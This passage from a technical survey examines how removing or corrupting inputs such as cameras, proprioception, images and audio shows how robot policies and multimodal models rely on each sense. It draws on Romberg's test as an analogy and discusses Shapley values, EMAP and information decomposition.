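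Refusals can also make a drop in accuracy look larger. GPT-6 Astra lost 34 points and Gemini 4 Argon lost 24, but much of that difference comes from how often each model declines to answer. The larger drop therefore doesn't necessarily mean that GPT-6 Astra relies more on pictures. It withheld an answer to 536 of the text-only questions because the picture was missing. It was right on about 38% of the remaining 580, while Gemini 4 Argon was right on 32% of the questions it answered. This does not show that GPT-6 Astra guesses better, because it may have answered only the easier questions.

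Only some newer models decline more often. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 declined 13% of the time and GPT-6 Astra 48%, while Google's rate stayed near 1% from Gemini 3.1 Pro to Gemini 4 Argon. Claude Opus 5 never pointed out a missing picture. The prompt asked for an answer without offering the option to decline, so these figures may understate how often the models would notice a missing picture if asked.

When all the models score only slightly lower without the pictures, the text may give away the answers, or the models may all be bad at reading that type of picture. Researchers can't tell which by comparing models, so they would need to give the questions to human experts, both with and without the pictures.

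## Robots with cameras and joint sensors under camera failure

Robots are the closest machine counterpart to Romberg's patients. Many robot arms combine cameras with proprioception, the sensing of joint and gripper position, so they have two sources of information about where the arm is. Unlike a vision-language model that answers a question once, a robot repeatedly moves and takes new readings, so a small error can grow, as a patient's sway can grow into a fall. A failing robot may also hit or drop something, which its success rate doesn't record.

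### Balancing without an inner ear

A humanoid robot without cameras is the nearest match to a person standing with closed eyes. Bhatt, Kaidanov and colleagues (2026), in *Blind Dexterity*, trained one to walk and withstand pushes. Its joint sensors provide proprioception, and an inertial sensor measures tilt and rotation much as the inner ear does. In simulation, the robot stayed upright in 96.1% of tests with the inertial sensor and in 90.4% without it.

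The robot can do without the inertial sensor because its joint sensors also indirectly measure force. A motor under load stops short of its target position, by an amount roughly proportional to the force. By comparing its last command with the measured joint angle, the robot can infer how the ground is pressing on its feet and therefore which way it is leaning. A version with neither the inertial sensor nor a record of its last command survived 89.1% of tests, but it was worse at keeping to the commanded speed and failed to recover from one especially hard push.

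Each version learned to balance with the senses it had, so these results are better evidence about long-term adaptation than about sudden loss. Bhatt and colleagues also note that researchers rarely isolate what each sense contributes in robots that combine vision with proprioception.

### Two policies with and without proprioception

Suh, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Blackout vs. Freeze*, isolated them for robot arms that pick up and move objects. They trained two versions of each of two vision-language-action policies, models that turn inputs into movements: π0.5 from Physical Intelligence and GR00T from NVIDIA. Only one version of each received proprioception, as eight numbers for the position and orientation of the gripper and the positions of its two fingers. Both versions received an instruction and pictures from two cameras, one viewing the whole scene and one on the robot's wrist.

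The researchers then made one camera fail, either by turning its image black or by freezing it on a single frame. The table shows how often π0.5 completed its task in simulation when the wrist camera was black from the start, with 150 attempts per cell.

| π0.5 | Cameras working | Wrist camera black |
|---|---|---|
| With proprioception | 95.3% | 21.3% |
| Without proprioception | 94.7% | 0.0% |

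While the cameras work, the version without proprioception has a success rate 0.6 percentage points lower than the version with it, a difference of one attempt in 150. When the wrist camera is black, the difference is 21.3 points. This is Romberg's pattern, in which a missing sense makes little difference until vision is also lost. Someone who tested the two versions only with working cameras might conclude that proprioception was useless.

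However, the version with proprioception, the healthy control, also failed nearly four times in five. So if we had only one robot and saw it fail with its wrist camera blacked out, we would learn little about its proprioception.

The comparison has two other limits. Suh and colleagues trained the two versions separately, once each, so part of the difference could come from chance variation in training. A score of 0.0% also cannot fall further, so the 21.3 points may understate how much proprioception matters. This problem is clearer for GR00T, which scored 8.0% with proprioception and 0.0% without it when the wrist camera was black, so the difference could not exceed 8 points.

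Faults that began later in the task largely avoid this problem. When the wrist camera went black shortly after the gripper had closed, π0.5's success rate fell from 95.3% to 77.3% with proprioception and from 96.0% to 20.0% without it. The model with proprioception, which corresponds to the healthy control in Romberg's test, still mostly succeeded, so this is better evidence of Romberg's pattern than the table above. GR00T's success rate fell from 98.0% to 58.0% with proprioception and from 94.7% to 20.0% without it.

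The researchers also ran π0.5 on a real arm that had to put a block in a bowl, with ten trials per condition. With the scene camera black, the version with proprioception succeeded nine times and the version without it never did. With the wrist camera black, both versions failed every time, but in a typical trial the arm with proprioception stayed at least 0.167 radians (about 10 degrees) from its joint limits, while the arm without it came within 0.007 radians (less than half a degree).

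### What the pictures had been covering for

A camera image of the workspace shows both the robot and the objects around it, while proprioception covers only the robot. Proprioception should therefore be able to compensate when the camera can't see the robot, but not when it can't see the objects. Suh and colleagues tested this in simulation by making parts of the scene invisible to one camera while leaving them physically in place. With everything visible, π0.5 succeeded in 93% to 97% of attempts.

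| Hidden from one camera | With proprioception | Without proprioception |
|---|---|---|
| Arm links and palm, scene camera | 63.3% | 18.7% |
| Whole robot, wrist camera | 49.3% | 6.7% |
| Objects, wrist camera | 2.7% | 2.7% |

Proprioception helped a great deal when the robot disappeared from view, but not at all when the objects disappeared. Romberg's test cannot give a result this specific. The result suggests that the policy without proprioception had been tracking its arm by sight, much as Marshall Hall's patient watched the ground to walk safely.

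### Failing for lack of practice

As with the black videos and images described earlier, a robot may fail on a black picture because the situation is new, even if its other inputs contain enough information to finish the task.

Suh and colleagues checked this by retraining the policies with the wrist image blacked out in 20% of examples. The table shows success when the wrist image is black. The first row differs slightly from the earlier figures because it comes from a separate evaluation.

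| Policy and training | With proprioception | Without proprioception |
|---|---|---|
| π0.5, ordinary | 20.7% | 0.7% |
| π0.5, with blackouts | 73.3% | 52.7% |
| GR00T, ordinary | 8.0% | 0.0% |
| GR00T, with blackouts | 93.3% | 79.3% |

After this training, GR00T succeeded in 79.3% of attempts with neither a wrist picture nor proprioception, so the scene camera must have provided most of the information it needed. Its original score of 0.0% shows that the policy could not work without the wrist picture, but does not show that the task required it. Similarly, Suh and colleagues write that the wrist camera's information about the hidden objects "must remain available", but this is true only of policies with ordinary training.

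Romberg's pattern was still present but weaker after the extra training. With working cameras, the retrained versions did about equally well with and without proprioception. With the wrist camera black, proprioception raised π0.5's score by 21 points and GR00T's by 14. None of the scores with the camera black was near zero, with or without proprioception.

Some of the harm from losing the scene camera came from how the policy processed a black picture. Replacing the black picture's embedding with the average embedding for normal pictures raised π0.5's success rate from 22.7% to 64.7% without retraining. However, the policy also knocked other objects about more often, in 13.3% of attempts instead of 6.7%. The same replacement made almost no difference for the wrist camera.

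A simple imitation of sensory reweighting did not work. When Suh and colleagues increased π0.5's attention to proprioception while the scene camera was black, its success rate fell from 24.7% without the increase to 0% at the strongest setting.

Removing an input can mislead a tester if the robot has never practised without it. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *PROOF*, trained a four-legged robot to cross rough ground, slopes and stairs using a depth camera and proprioception. A teacher policy learned from a map of the terrain, and a second policy learned to imitate it using the camera. The researchers hid the map at random during the teacher's training, so the teacher also had to learn to walk by feel. They compared the resulting robot with one whose teacher had always had the map.

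In simulation with severely corrupted camera images, the robot whose teacher had always had the map failed all 100 attempted crossings on each of five kinds of terrain. The robot whose teacher had practised without the map succeeded in 95% to 100% of attempts. Both robots had intact proprioception, but a doctor applying Romberg's reasoning to the first would have wrongly suspected a proprioceptive fault.

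Wang and colleagues also gave their robot a mechanism that detects and blocks bad images. A version with the same practice but without the mechanism still succeeded in 73% to 96% of attempts, so practice accounts for most of the improvement. How a policy combines its inputs may also matter. The legged robot in *KiVi* (2025) kept walking steadily, if cautiously, with its camera fully covered. A variant that did not keep vision and proprioception separate was less stable and sometimes pitched abruptly.

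### Absent and outdated pictures

Suh and colleagues found that a frozen camera image usually did more damage than a black one. Unlike a black image, a frozen one contains information about the scene that was once correct. The table gives success rates on three sets of tasks for the versions with proprioception. The faults were present from the start, and each cell covers 450 attempts.

| Camera fault | π0.5 | GR00T |
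|---|---|---|
| None | 93.1% | 98.7% |
| Scene camera black | 28.9% | 51.6% |
| Scene camera frozen | 5.8% | 9.3% |
| Wrist camera black | 13.1% | 12.2% |
| Wrist camera frozen | 3.6% | 0.0% |

A frozen camera image resembles the sway-referenced floor described earlier, because in both cases the signal hardly changes however much the body moves. As the arm moves towards an object, the image still shows it at its starting point, so the policy may keep issuing commands that made sense a few seconds ago.

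The researchers compared the direction of each movement command with the one the policy gave under normal vision, using a score of 1 for the same direction, 0 for no relation and −1 for the opposite. With a frozen wrist camera, the typical score was 0.99 or 1.00 during the first second. From 2.5 to 4 seconds, it was between −0.10 and 0.13, depending on the policy. A black wrist picture could change the commands at once, reducing the score to 0.50 within the first second for GR00T without proprioception.

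A frozen camera image is accurate when the fault begins and becomes misleading only as the robot moves. A test that compares only a policy's next command with and without the fault would therefore miss most of the harm from freezing.

Proprioception helped much less against freezing than against blackout. When the scene camera froze from the start, proprioception added only 1.4 points to π0.5's score and 6.6 to GR00T's on the first set of tasks. The robot has correct information about its arm, but the picture contradicts that information. But most of these scores are close to zero, so they could understate the benefit.

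An outdated picture is sometimes better than none. When the wrist camera failed after the gripper had closed, π0.5 without proprioception succeeded in 42.7% of attempts with a frozen picture and only 20.0% with a black one. This is probably because the wrist camera moves with the gripper, so a held object stays in roughly the same part of the picture and an old frame remains fairly accurate.

### The same success rate with different harm

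Two faults can reduce the success rate to the same level but cause very different behavior in the robot. The next table covers wrist-camera faults present from the start of the task. "Too fast" is the percentage of attempts in which a joint exceeded the manufacturer's speed limit. "High force" is the percentage in which the recorded contact force stayed above 100 newtons for about a quarter of a second.

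| Policy | Wrist picture | Success | Too fast | High force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 with proprioception | Black | 21.3% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| | Frozen | 0.0% | 38.0% | 36.0% |
| π0.5 without | Black | 0.0% | 21.3% | 2.0% |
| | Frozen | 0.7% | 65.3% | 30.0% |
| GR00T with proprioception | Black | 8.0% | 3.3% | 3.3% |
| | Frozen | 0.0% | 82.0% | 28.0% |
| GR00T without | Black | 0.0% | 18.0% | 0.0% |
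| | Frozen | 0.0% | 90.0% | 33.3% |

The last two rows make the cleanest comparison. GR00T without proprioception never succeeded under either fault, so its success rate is the same for both. Yet a joint moved too fast in 18% of attempts with a black picture and 90% with a frozen one. This difference cannot come from successful attempts ending early and leaving less time for an accident, because there were none.

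Freezing the picture also put nearby objects at more risk than blacking it out. With a frozen wrist camera, π0.5 with proprioception displaced an object it was not supposed to move in 42.7% of attempts, compared with 5.3% when the picture was black. One reason may be that policies tend to give smaller movement commands when a picture is black, which makes the arm less likely to hit anything.

Robots dropped more objects when the wrist picture went black than when it froze. When it went black after the gripper had closed, the versions without proprioception dropped the object in 28.7% of attempts for π0.5 and 42.7% for GR00T. With a frozen picture, both rates were 6.7%. An old picture of a gripper holding an object may be enough to keep the gripper closed. Finger-position readings would serve the same purpose, which fits the lower drop rates of the versions with proprioception when the picture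 went black (4.0% for π0.5 and 6.7% for GR00T).

A robot can also cause harm in a trial that counts as a success. In two of the nine successful trials with a black scene camera, the real arm touched something other than the block. This did not happen in any trial with working cameras.

### When a second sense makes a robot worse

In Suh and colleagues' tests with working cameras, proprioception made little difference, but Lu, Xia and colleagues (2026) found that adding it reduced performance by 15.8% in *When would Vision-Proprioception Policies Fail in Robotic Manipulation?* In their main comparison, over eight simulated tasks, policies succeeded in an average of 72.6% of attempts with vision alone and 62.8% with both inputs. On real robots, over six tasks, policies succeeded in 76 of 120 attempts with vision alone and 52 of 120 with both.

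To find out when the joint-sensor input did harm, researchers let a vision-only policy carry out an assembly task but replaced its actions for ten time steps with those of a policy that had both inputs. Both policies received the same observations. The swap made little difference while the arm was moving steadily forward, but it clearly reduced success when the arm had to locate the base or fit the parts together. At these points, the arm's motion changes and it has to find a target.

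The swap shows that the combined policy acts worse at those moments, but not why. Another experiment supports poor use of vision as the explanation. Lu and colleagues froze the visual part of the combined policy and trained a new output stage to act on it alone. This version succeeded in 61% of assembly attempts, compared with 74% when they did the same with a policy trained to make better use of vision.

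The second experiment is Romberg's test with the senses reversed. The researchers removed proprioception, which the policy had relied on heavily, and found that its vision was weak. The policy with better visual training served as a healthy control.

Their explanation concerns how the policy learns. Training changes each part of a policy by an amount that depends on how much error is left. Suppose the policy adds a contribution *v* from vision to a contribution *s* from proprioception, and the correct action is *a*. The squared error is (*s* + *v* − *a*)², and its slope with respect to *v* is

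2(*s* + *v* − *a*)

As a made-up example, suppose the correct action is 10 and vision contributes nothing yet. If proprioception also contributes nothing, the slope is −20. If proprioception already contributes 9, the slope is −2, so the visual part receives a tenth as much correction.

A policy tends to rely more on proprioception than on the camera because proprioceptive data is so concise. When a gripper closes, a few pixels change in the image, while one of the proprioceptive numbers goes from 1 to 0. In the training demonstrations, such numbers are good predictors of the next movement. But they contain no information about where an object is, so the policy does badly when the object's position varies.

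Lu and colleagues' remedy is to slow down learning from proprioception, especially when the motion is probably changing. This raised the average for the eight simulated tasks to 80.7%, well above vision alone. Hiding proprioception at random during training raised it to only 73.3%. Proprioception was therefore useful as long as it did not hold back learning from vision. The improvement fits the explanation but does not prove it, since changing the training could have helped in other ways.

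The way a policy receives proprioception also affects its performance. In *GeoProp*, Zhao, Qian and colleagues (2026) linked the robot's position to the matching place in the camera image and improved one type of policy by 8.7% across 63 simulated tasks. *When Absolute State Fails* (2026) compares ways of encoding proprioception and describes the literature as unclear about the benefits of adding it at all.

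### Moving the table

In *Do You Need Proprioceptive States in Visuomotor Policies?*, Zhao, Lu and colleagues (2025) found a much larger harm. They trained π0, the predecessor of π0.5, to put a pen in a holder on a table 80 cm high. With proprioception, the robot succeeded in all 30 attempts at that height and in none at 72 cm or 90 cm.

They then corrected the height reading by hand to match the new table, and the robot succeeded in all 30 attempts at both heights. The pictures and the physical arrangement had not changed, so the height reading alone had caused the failure. The policy had apparently learned to make certain movements at certain heights.

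Removing proprioception also raised average success at new table heights from 0% to 85% across three tasks, and average success with objects moved sideways from 6% to 64% over a wider set of tasks. In familiar arrangements, policies with and without proprioception did about equally well.

The result depends on two conditions. The policy has to give its movements relative to the gripper's current position, since every other way of expressing them gave 0% success in new arrangements. The cameras also have to show enough of the task. With only an overhead camera, success at new table heights was 22%, compared with 98% after the researchers added two wide-angle wrist cameras. The training data also encouraged the shortcut, because the researchers in the 2025 study deliberately kept the table at one height and the objects within a small area.

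A camera can provide the same kind of shortcut. When the researchers raised the table to 100 cm, the policy without proprioception failed every time with the overhead camera and succeeded every time without it. The wrist cameras moved with the arm, so their views stayed familiar, while the overhead view changed with the table.

Suh and colleagues disturbed something different, so their results do not necessarily contradict these. Both teams found that proprioception hardly mattered with a familiar arrangement and working cameras. It helped when a camera failed and did harm when the table moved. Removing it permanently would therefore protect a robot against a moved table but leave it more vulnerable to camera failure. *ReViP* (2026), which deals with robots that act as if they had finished a task when they have not, also warns that simply removing proprioception does not cure over-reliance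 on it and can make performance worse.

### Choosing a hand before looking

A robot's starting pose can also act as a shortcut. In *Policy-Induced Hand Priors in Humanoid Dual-Arm Manipulation*, Jung and Park (2026) tested GR00T policies on a two-armed humanoid that had to pick up an apple. From one starting pose, a policy kept reaching with the robot's right hand even when the apple was on the left.

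Blacking out the right wrist camera reduced these wrong-handed attempts from 97.1% to 40.5%, while blacking out the left one reduced them only to 88.2%. The right camera's images therefore contributed to the mistake but were not its only cause. Jung and Park interpret these figures as the policy's sensitivity to each camera, not each camera's share of the cause, because a blacked-out image may be unlike anything in the training data.

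They then changed the starting angles of two joints in the right arm to match a pose that did not have the problem. Wrong-handed attempts fell from 7 out of 8 to 0 out of 4. The opposite change, applied to the good pose, raised them from 0 out of 12 to 7 out of 7. Changing two other joints had no such effect. There were few trials, but the reversal makes chance an unlikely explanation.

This experiment shows that the arm's pose affects the choice of hand. It can't show whether the policy uses the joint readings or the camera's view of the arm, because moving a joint changes both. The table experiment avoided this problem by correcting the height reading without moving the robot.

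More varied training helped here too. In an earlier set of demonstrations, the starting pose revealed which side the apple was on. Jung and Park then collected demonstrations from eight poses, each with the apple on either side. With the new demonstrations, average success over six test poses rose from 5.8% to 63.3% for a policy with one camera and from 14.2% to 72.5% for one that also had wrist cameras.

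### Reliance changes during a task

A robot's reliance on a sense can change from one moment to the next. Suh and colleagues measured this by giving a policy the current picture from one camera and a picture ten frames old from the other, then checking which picture the policy's command matched more closely. The table gives the percentage of commands that followed the wrist camera, for the versions with proprioception.

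| Stage of the task | π0.5 | GR00T |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 77.0% | 88.5% |
| Just before the gripper closes | 58.5% | 79.0% |
| Carrying the object | 38.5% | 52.5% |
| Near the end | 72.3% | 70.0% |

Both policies followed the wrist camera least while carrying an object. The figures come from 61 to 100 recorded moments per stage. A policy may respond differently to a missing picture than to conflicting ones.

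Each camera's influence also depended on the gripper's distance from the target. In another test, the researchers moved the target by 3 cm in one camera's picture only. When the gripper was within 6 cm of the target, a shift in the scene picture alone changed π0.5's command 3% as much as a shift in both pictures did. At 24 to 40 cm, the figure was 38%. The wrist picture had more influence than the scene picture at every distance, and its influence was greatest close up.

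These changes help explain why the timing of a fault matters so much. The table shows how often π0.5 with proprioception succeeded when one camera froze.

| Frozen camera | From the start | After the gripper closed |
|---|---|---|
| Scene | 2.7% | 6.7% |
| Wrist | 0.0% | 69.3% |

Less of the task remains after the gripper closes whichever camera freezes, so this does not explain why only the wrist fault became so much less harmful. An evaluator who froze each camera from the start would conclude that π0.5 relied heavily on both, but waiting until the gripper had closed would suggest that it relied mainly on the scene camera.

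## Why one-at-a-time removal misleads when inputs overlap or interact

In the robot experiments, proprioception seemed almost useless until a camera also failed. The same can happen with any two inputs that carry the same information, because the system can use either one. Removing one input at a time can also overstate an input's importance. If a task needs two inputs together, removing either one ruins performance, so each seems solely responsible for it.

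### Two inputs, four measurements

Let v(S) be a system's performance when only the inputs in the set S are present, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. With two inputs, A and B, the possible values are v(none), v(A), v(B) and v(AB). Removing A from the full system lowers performance by v(AB) − v(B).

Suppose a model has to name an animal from a photograph and a recording of its call. Either input is enough, so v(A) = v(B) = v(AB) = 1, and removing either one does not lower performance. An experimenter who removed one input at a time might conclude that the model used neither.

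Now suppose the model has to say whether the photograph and the recording are of the same species, when each is equally likely to be of a cat or a dog. Neither input helps on its own, because the other is as likely to match it as not. So v(A) = v(B) = 0 while v(AB) = 1, and removing either input reduces v from 1 to 0. The two drops add up to 2, although v was only 1 with both inputs present. The answer depends on whether the two species differ, a kind of rule logicians call exclusive-or (XOR).

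The Shapley value, which comes from game theory, avoids both mistakes. It was originally a way to divide a reward fairly among cooperating players. Applied to a model, it averages what an input adds over every order in which an experimenter could supply the inputs. For n inputs, the value of input i is

φ(i) = sum over all sets S without i of [|S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [v(S with i) − v(S)]

where |S| is the number of inputs in S. For two inputs this becomes

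φ(A) = ½ × [v(A) − v(none)] + ½ × [v(AB) − v(B)]

When the model names the animal, φ(A) is ½ × 1 + ½ × 0, or one half. When it compares the species, φ(A) is ½ × 0 + ½ × 1, which is also one half. Shapley values always add up to the right total, but they are the same for two inputs that duplicate each other as for two that are useless without each other.

A second quantity, the interaction term, separates them:

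v(AB) − v(A) − v(B) + v(none)

This is what A adds when B is present minus what A adds when B is absent. The table includes a third case, in which each input provides the answers to a different half of the questions.

| | v(none) | v(A) | v(B) | v(AB) | Cost of removing either | Shapley value of each | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same information | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | ½ | −1 |
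| Exclusive-or | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | ½ | +1 |
| Separate halves | 0 | ½ | ½ | 1 | ½ | ½ | 0 |

For the robot policy π0.5, the interaction between proprioception and the wrist camera was about −0.21, which indicates overlap.

An experimenter therefore needs results for every combination of inputs, and even those can be ambiguous. For example, a test that is half naming animals and half comparing species gives the same four values as the last row of the table. Keeping the result for each question would resolve this, because the naming questions can be answered from either input, while the comparison questions need both.

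The number of input combinations doubles with each added input. Three inputs have 8, ten have 1,024 and twenty have more than a million. Removing only single inputs and pairs from the full system takes fewer tests: 56 for ten inputs, including one of the full system. But if three inputs carry the same information, removing any two of them still doesn't reduce performance, so these tests would not reveal the overlap.

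### All eight combinations of video, sound and text

The *Omni-Modal Dissonance Benchmark* provides the full table for three inputs. The reliance figures given earlier, which put text far ahead of video and audio, come from corrupting one input at a time. The benchmark uses 27 objects and events, such as a barking dog, which people recognised 93% to 95% of the time from video, sound or a written passage alone. To corrupt an input, the researchers replaced it with one that showed or described something else. Each question asks for a fact about the original object and has five options, including declining to answer.

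The table shows the average accuracy of ten models on the version with computer-generated video and sound.

| Inputs left intact | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Video, text and audio | 90.0% |
| Video and text | 89.3% |
| Text and audio | 83.9% |
| Video and audio | 70.5% |
| Text | 79.6% |
| Video | 68.7% |
| Audio | 36.4% |
| None | 52.6% |

Corrupting the video lowers the score by 6.1 points and corrupting the text lowers it by 19.5, a total of 25.6. Corrupting both at once lowers it by 53.6, more than twice that total. Each input had been compensating when the other was corrupted, perhaps because two inputs that agree can outweigh one that does not. Audio also matters more than it appears to when it is the only input corrupted. Corrupting it lowers the score by 0.7 points when the other inputs are intact but by 4.3 when the video is already corrupted.

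These averages give Shapley values of about 27 points for text, 15 for video and −4 for audio. Audio's value is negative in seven of the ten models, and the paper concludes that audio makes most of them perform worse.

That conclusion seems too strong, because the negative value comes from the last two rows of the table. When all three inputs are wrong, the correct response is nearly always to decline, so the 52.6% mostly measures how often models decline. The other rows mostly measure how often models get the fact right. Audio looks harmful because the calculation subtracts one kind of score from the other. In the three comparisons where at least one other input is intact, intact audio raises average accuracy. If v(none) were 20%, the rate for guessing, audio's Shapley value would be about +7 points.

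Individual models fit this explanation. When every input was corrupted, Gemini 2.0 often declined to answer, so it was right 81.8% of the time. Its audio value was −24 points. VideoLLaMA2 rarely declined and was right only 16.1% of the time, and its audio value was +14 points.

The 36.4% is also a poor measure of how well the models process sound, because the video and text were misleading rather than missing. They usually depicted two different things, so all three inputs disagreed, and a model may have had only the answer options as a clue to which input to follow. Without those options, the accuracy of two versions of Qwen3-Omni with two corrupted inputs fell to between 3% and 9%. Accuracy was lowest when only the text was intact, although intact text had given the best results with options.

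### Using an input and still being wrong

Parcalabescu and Frank (2022), in *MM-SHAP*, object to measuring reliance by accuracy at all. A model may use a picture and still answer wrongly, in which case removing the picture hardly changes its score. Accuracy can also mislead when the model is right. Suppose a model correctly reports that a picture of a dog does not match a caption about a cat. If an experimenter deletes the picture, the model will probably still report a mismatch, so its accuracy stays the same even though it had used the picture.

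Their alternative is to calculate Shapley values for the model's output, such as the probability it gives to a match, whether or not that output is correct. They treat each piece of text and each patch of the picture as a separate input. With 16 of each, there are more than four billion combinations, so they test a random sample of 65. They then add up the absolute values of the contributions within each modality and report each modality's share of the total. If one patch raises the probability by 0.3 and another lowers it by 0.3, together they add 0.6 to the picture's total instead of 0.

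Of the six models tested, CLIP used text and pictures about equally, LXMERT leaned towards the picture, and four versions of ALBEF leaned towards the text. Earlier studies had disagreed about which modality such models favour. Gat and colleagues shuffled inputs and found that text consistently mattered more. *Vision-and-Language or Vision-for-Language?* (2021) reached the opposite conclusion using cross-modal input ablation, which removes one modality and measures how well a model predicts the other.

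In that study, five models had to fill in hidden words in a caption, given the whole picture, the picture without the object that the word referred to, or no picture. Removing the whole picture reduced performance most, by up to 25%, and left the models worse than language-only models adapted to the same kind of text. But removing the caption made very little difference to how well they predicted the categories of objects in the picture.

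Parcalabescu and Frank attribute the disagreement to the use of performance scores, and note that the two studies had only LXMERT in common. The tasks may also explain some of it, since a model can depend on pictures for one task and on text for another. Many visual questions can be guessed without the picture, but a hidden word in a caption may be hard to guess that way. When part of a scene is hidden, the rest may be enough to identify an object without a caption.

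As with other Shapley values, an even MM-SHAP split between text and picture could mean that the two duplicate each other or that neither is useful alone. MM-SHAP also hides image patches by setting them to zero, which can disturb a model for the reasons described earlier.

### Does the model combine its inputs at all?

A model could read a caption and a picture separately, score each, and add the scores. In such an additive model, a picture contributes the same amount whatever the caption is. Hessel and Lee (2020), in *Does my multimodal model learn cross-modal interactions?*, devised a way to test whether a classifier does anything more than this. Their method, empirical multimodally-additive function projection (EMAP), replaces a model's scores with the closest ones an additive model could give:

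1. Run the model on every text in the test set with every image, including pairs that do not belong together.
2. For each text, average the scores over all the images.
3. For each image, average the scores over all the texts.
4. For each original pair, add the text's average to the image's average and subtract the overall average.
5. Compare the accuracy of these new scores with the accuracy of the original ones.

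A model might give a score of 1 when a text and an image differ in some yes/no feature and 0 when they agree. If that feature is evenly split among the texts and among the images, every average is 0.5, so every new score is 0.5 + 0.5 − 0.5 = 0.5, and a model that was always right now does no better than chance.

The result is different if the model gives a 1 only when both features are "yes". The new scores are 0.75 for yes and yes, 0.25 for one of each, and −0.25 for no and no. Any cutoff between 0.25 and 0.75 gives the right answer every time, so EMAP would show no loss of accuracy, although the answer depends on both inputs. EMAP detects an interaction only when adding up separate evidence from each input cannot produce the same answers. An additive model can reproduce all 16 possible rules for two yes/no features except exclusive-or and its opposite, but it usually fails on more complex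 rules. Hessel and Lee sampled more than five million random logical rules for inputs with three features each, and additive models could not fit any of them perfectly.

EMAP lowered LXMERT's accuracy from 70.3% to 40.5% on VQA 2.0, the dataset that Goyal and colleagues balanced with paired pictures. LXMERT was therefore combining the question with the picture, as the dataset's design requires. Always giving the most common answer scored 23.4%, so separate evidence from each input still improved accuracy.

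Hessel and Lee then tried seven tasks based on social-media posts, such as judging the sentiment of a tweet with a picture. On six of them, EMAP barely lowered the best model's score. On one set of tweets, a model that could use interactions scored 80.9% and a simple additive model 76.1%. The first model still scored 80.7% after EMAP removed its interactions, so nearly all of its lead came from better use of each input separately.

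These results describe particular models and datasets, and do not prove that the tasks never need interactions. Hessel and Lee suggest that the models may have had too little training data to learn interactions, or that the text and image encoders may have been too weak. EMAP also takes a lot of computation, since 500 examples require 250,000 runs. It needs scores for a fixed list of answers, so it suits classifiers better than models that write free text.

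### Unique, redundant and synergistic information

Partial information decomposition describes overlap and interaction in terms of information, meaning how much an input reduces uncertainty about the answer. It divides the information that A and B give about an answer Y into four parts. Redundant information (R) is available from either input. Each input may have unique information, U(A) or U(B), that the other lacks. Synergy (Syn) is available only from the two together. The parts satisfy three equations:

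I(A, B; Y) = R + U(A) + U(B) + Syn

I(A; Y) = R + U(A)

I(B; Y) = R + U(B)

Subtracting the third equation from the first gives the information lost when an experimenter removes A and keeps B. *How Vision Becomes Language* (2026), which uses this framework to study vision-language models layer by layer, writes the result as

I(A; Y | B) = U(A) + Syn

The loss from removing input A or input B alone does not include redundancy, the information that both inputs carry. Synergy is included in both losses, so adding them counts it twice.

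The measurements alone cannot determine the four parts because they give only three equations. This is the same ambiguity as in the test that mixed naming with comparing. Researchers therefore have to add a definition. In a common approach, they consider every hypothetical version of the data in which each input on its own has the same relationship to the answer as in the real data, but the two inputs may occur together differently. The least information that the pair gives about the answer in any of these versions counts as redundant and unique information. Any additional information that the pair gives in the real data is synergy.

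Ma and Yu (2025), in *Explainable Multimodal Regression via Information Decomposition*, built this definition into models that predict numbers. To make the calculation feasible, they trained the models so that the internal representations and the target roughly followed a joint normal distribution. In one experiment, using recordings of a robot arm inserting a triangular peg into a hole, the model predicted the next position and rotation of the end of the arm from a camera image and force readings.

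| Information about the arm's next position | Amount | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Unique to vision | 10.90 | 88.6% |
| Unique to touch | 0.00 | 0.0% |
| Redundant | 0.824 | 6.7% |
| Synergistic | 0.575 | 4.7% |

By the equation above, removing touch would lose only the synergy, less than 5% of the total, while removing vision would lose 93%. Touch carries some information on its own, but vision supplies all of it too. These figures apply only to predicting where the arm will be. Touch might matter far more for judging whether the peg is stuck.

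Some of Ma and Yu's other figures are harder to trust. For a set of film-review clips with sentiment ratings, they estimate about 9.8 units of information from sound and text together and 9.7 from sound and video. Yet predictions from sound and text correlated with the true ratings at 0.66, and those from sound and video at only 0.15. Sound and video cannot contain almost as much usable information about the ratings as sound and text if they predict them so much less accurately. The estimates come from the end of training and the correlations from test data, so overfitting may explain the mismatch. The robot figures are more believable because that model predicted the test data very well.

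### Synergy in vision-language models

Xiu, Luo and Nakayama (2026), in *A Comprehensive Information-Decomposition Analysis of Large Vision-Language Models*, applied the same definition to 26 open models and four multiple-choice benchmarks. They estimated what each modality contributes alone by replacing the other's embeddings with random values of typical size and spread. They decomposed the information about each model's own answers, without using the correct answers.

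Redundancy and vision's unique information were small throughout, so the models differed mainly in synergy and language's unique information. Synergy was high on MMBench, a general test of visual reasoning, and on POPE's questions about objects. It was lower on a medical benchmark and on Reefknot, another test for false descriptions. Some model families, such as InternVL and Qwen-VL, had relatively high synergy, while Gemma 3 and Cambrian relied more on language.

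High synergy here means little more than that the model uses the picture to answer the question, though the word "synergy" may suggest something more sophisticated. A picture without a question does not determine an answer, so the picture can provide little unique information, however well the model recognizes what is in it. If the question is "Is there a dog?", finding the dog counts as synergy because the answer depends on both the question and the picture.

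This also helps explain how well synergy predicted the effect of removing the image. Across the 26 models, the correlation between synergy and the drop in accuracy was 0.81 on MMBench and 0.74 on POPE, but 0.46 and 0.40 on the other two benchmarks. In theory, removing the image should lose U(vision) + Syn, and U(vision) was small, so the loss should be close to synergy alone. The correlation is a useful check because Xiu and colleagues estimated synergy with random values but measured the drop by leaving the image out. But since the two quantities should be nearly equal anyway, their agreement is weak evidence that the decomposition adds anything to ordinary removal.

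Xiu and colleagues also retrained LLaVA-1.5 to see how synergy develops. Synergy stayed low during the first stage, when only the connection between the image encoder and the language model was trained. It rose in the second stage, when the language model itself was trained on instructions about pictures.

### Extra inputs that do harm

None of the four parts of the decomposition can be negative, because an ideal reader could always ignore an unhelpful input, but real models sometimes cannot. In *OmniGUI*, Henry, Lin and colleagues (2026) tested models that operate smartphone apps. At each of 2,579 steps, a model received a screenshot, a video clip of the screen and the accompanying sound, and had to choose the next action. The researchers sorted the tasks by whether a person could choose every action from the screenshots and the record of earlier actions.

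The table shows how often two models chose exactly the right action, including where to tap. In the last two columns, the sound and video were irrelevant.

| Inputs besides the screenshot | Gemini 2.5 Flash, sound or video essential | Gemini 2.5 Flash, screenshot enough | Gemini 3 Pro, screenshot enough |
|---|---|---|---|
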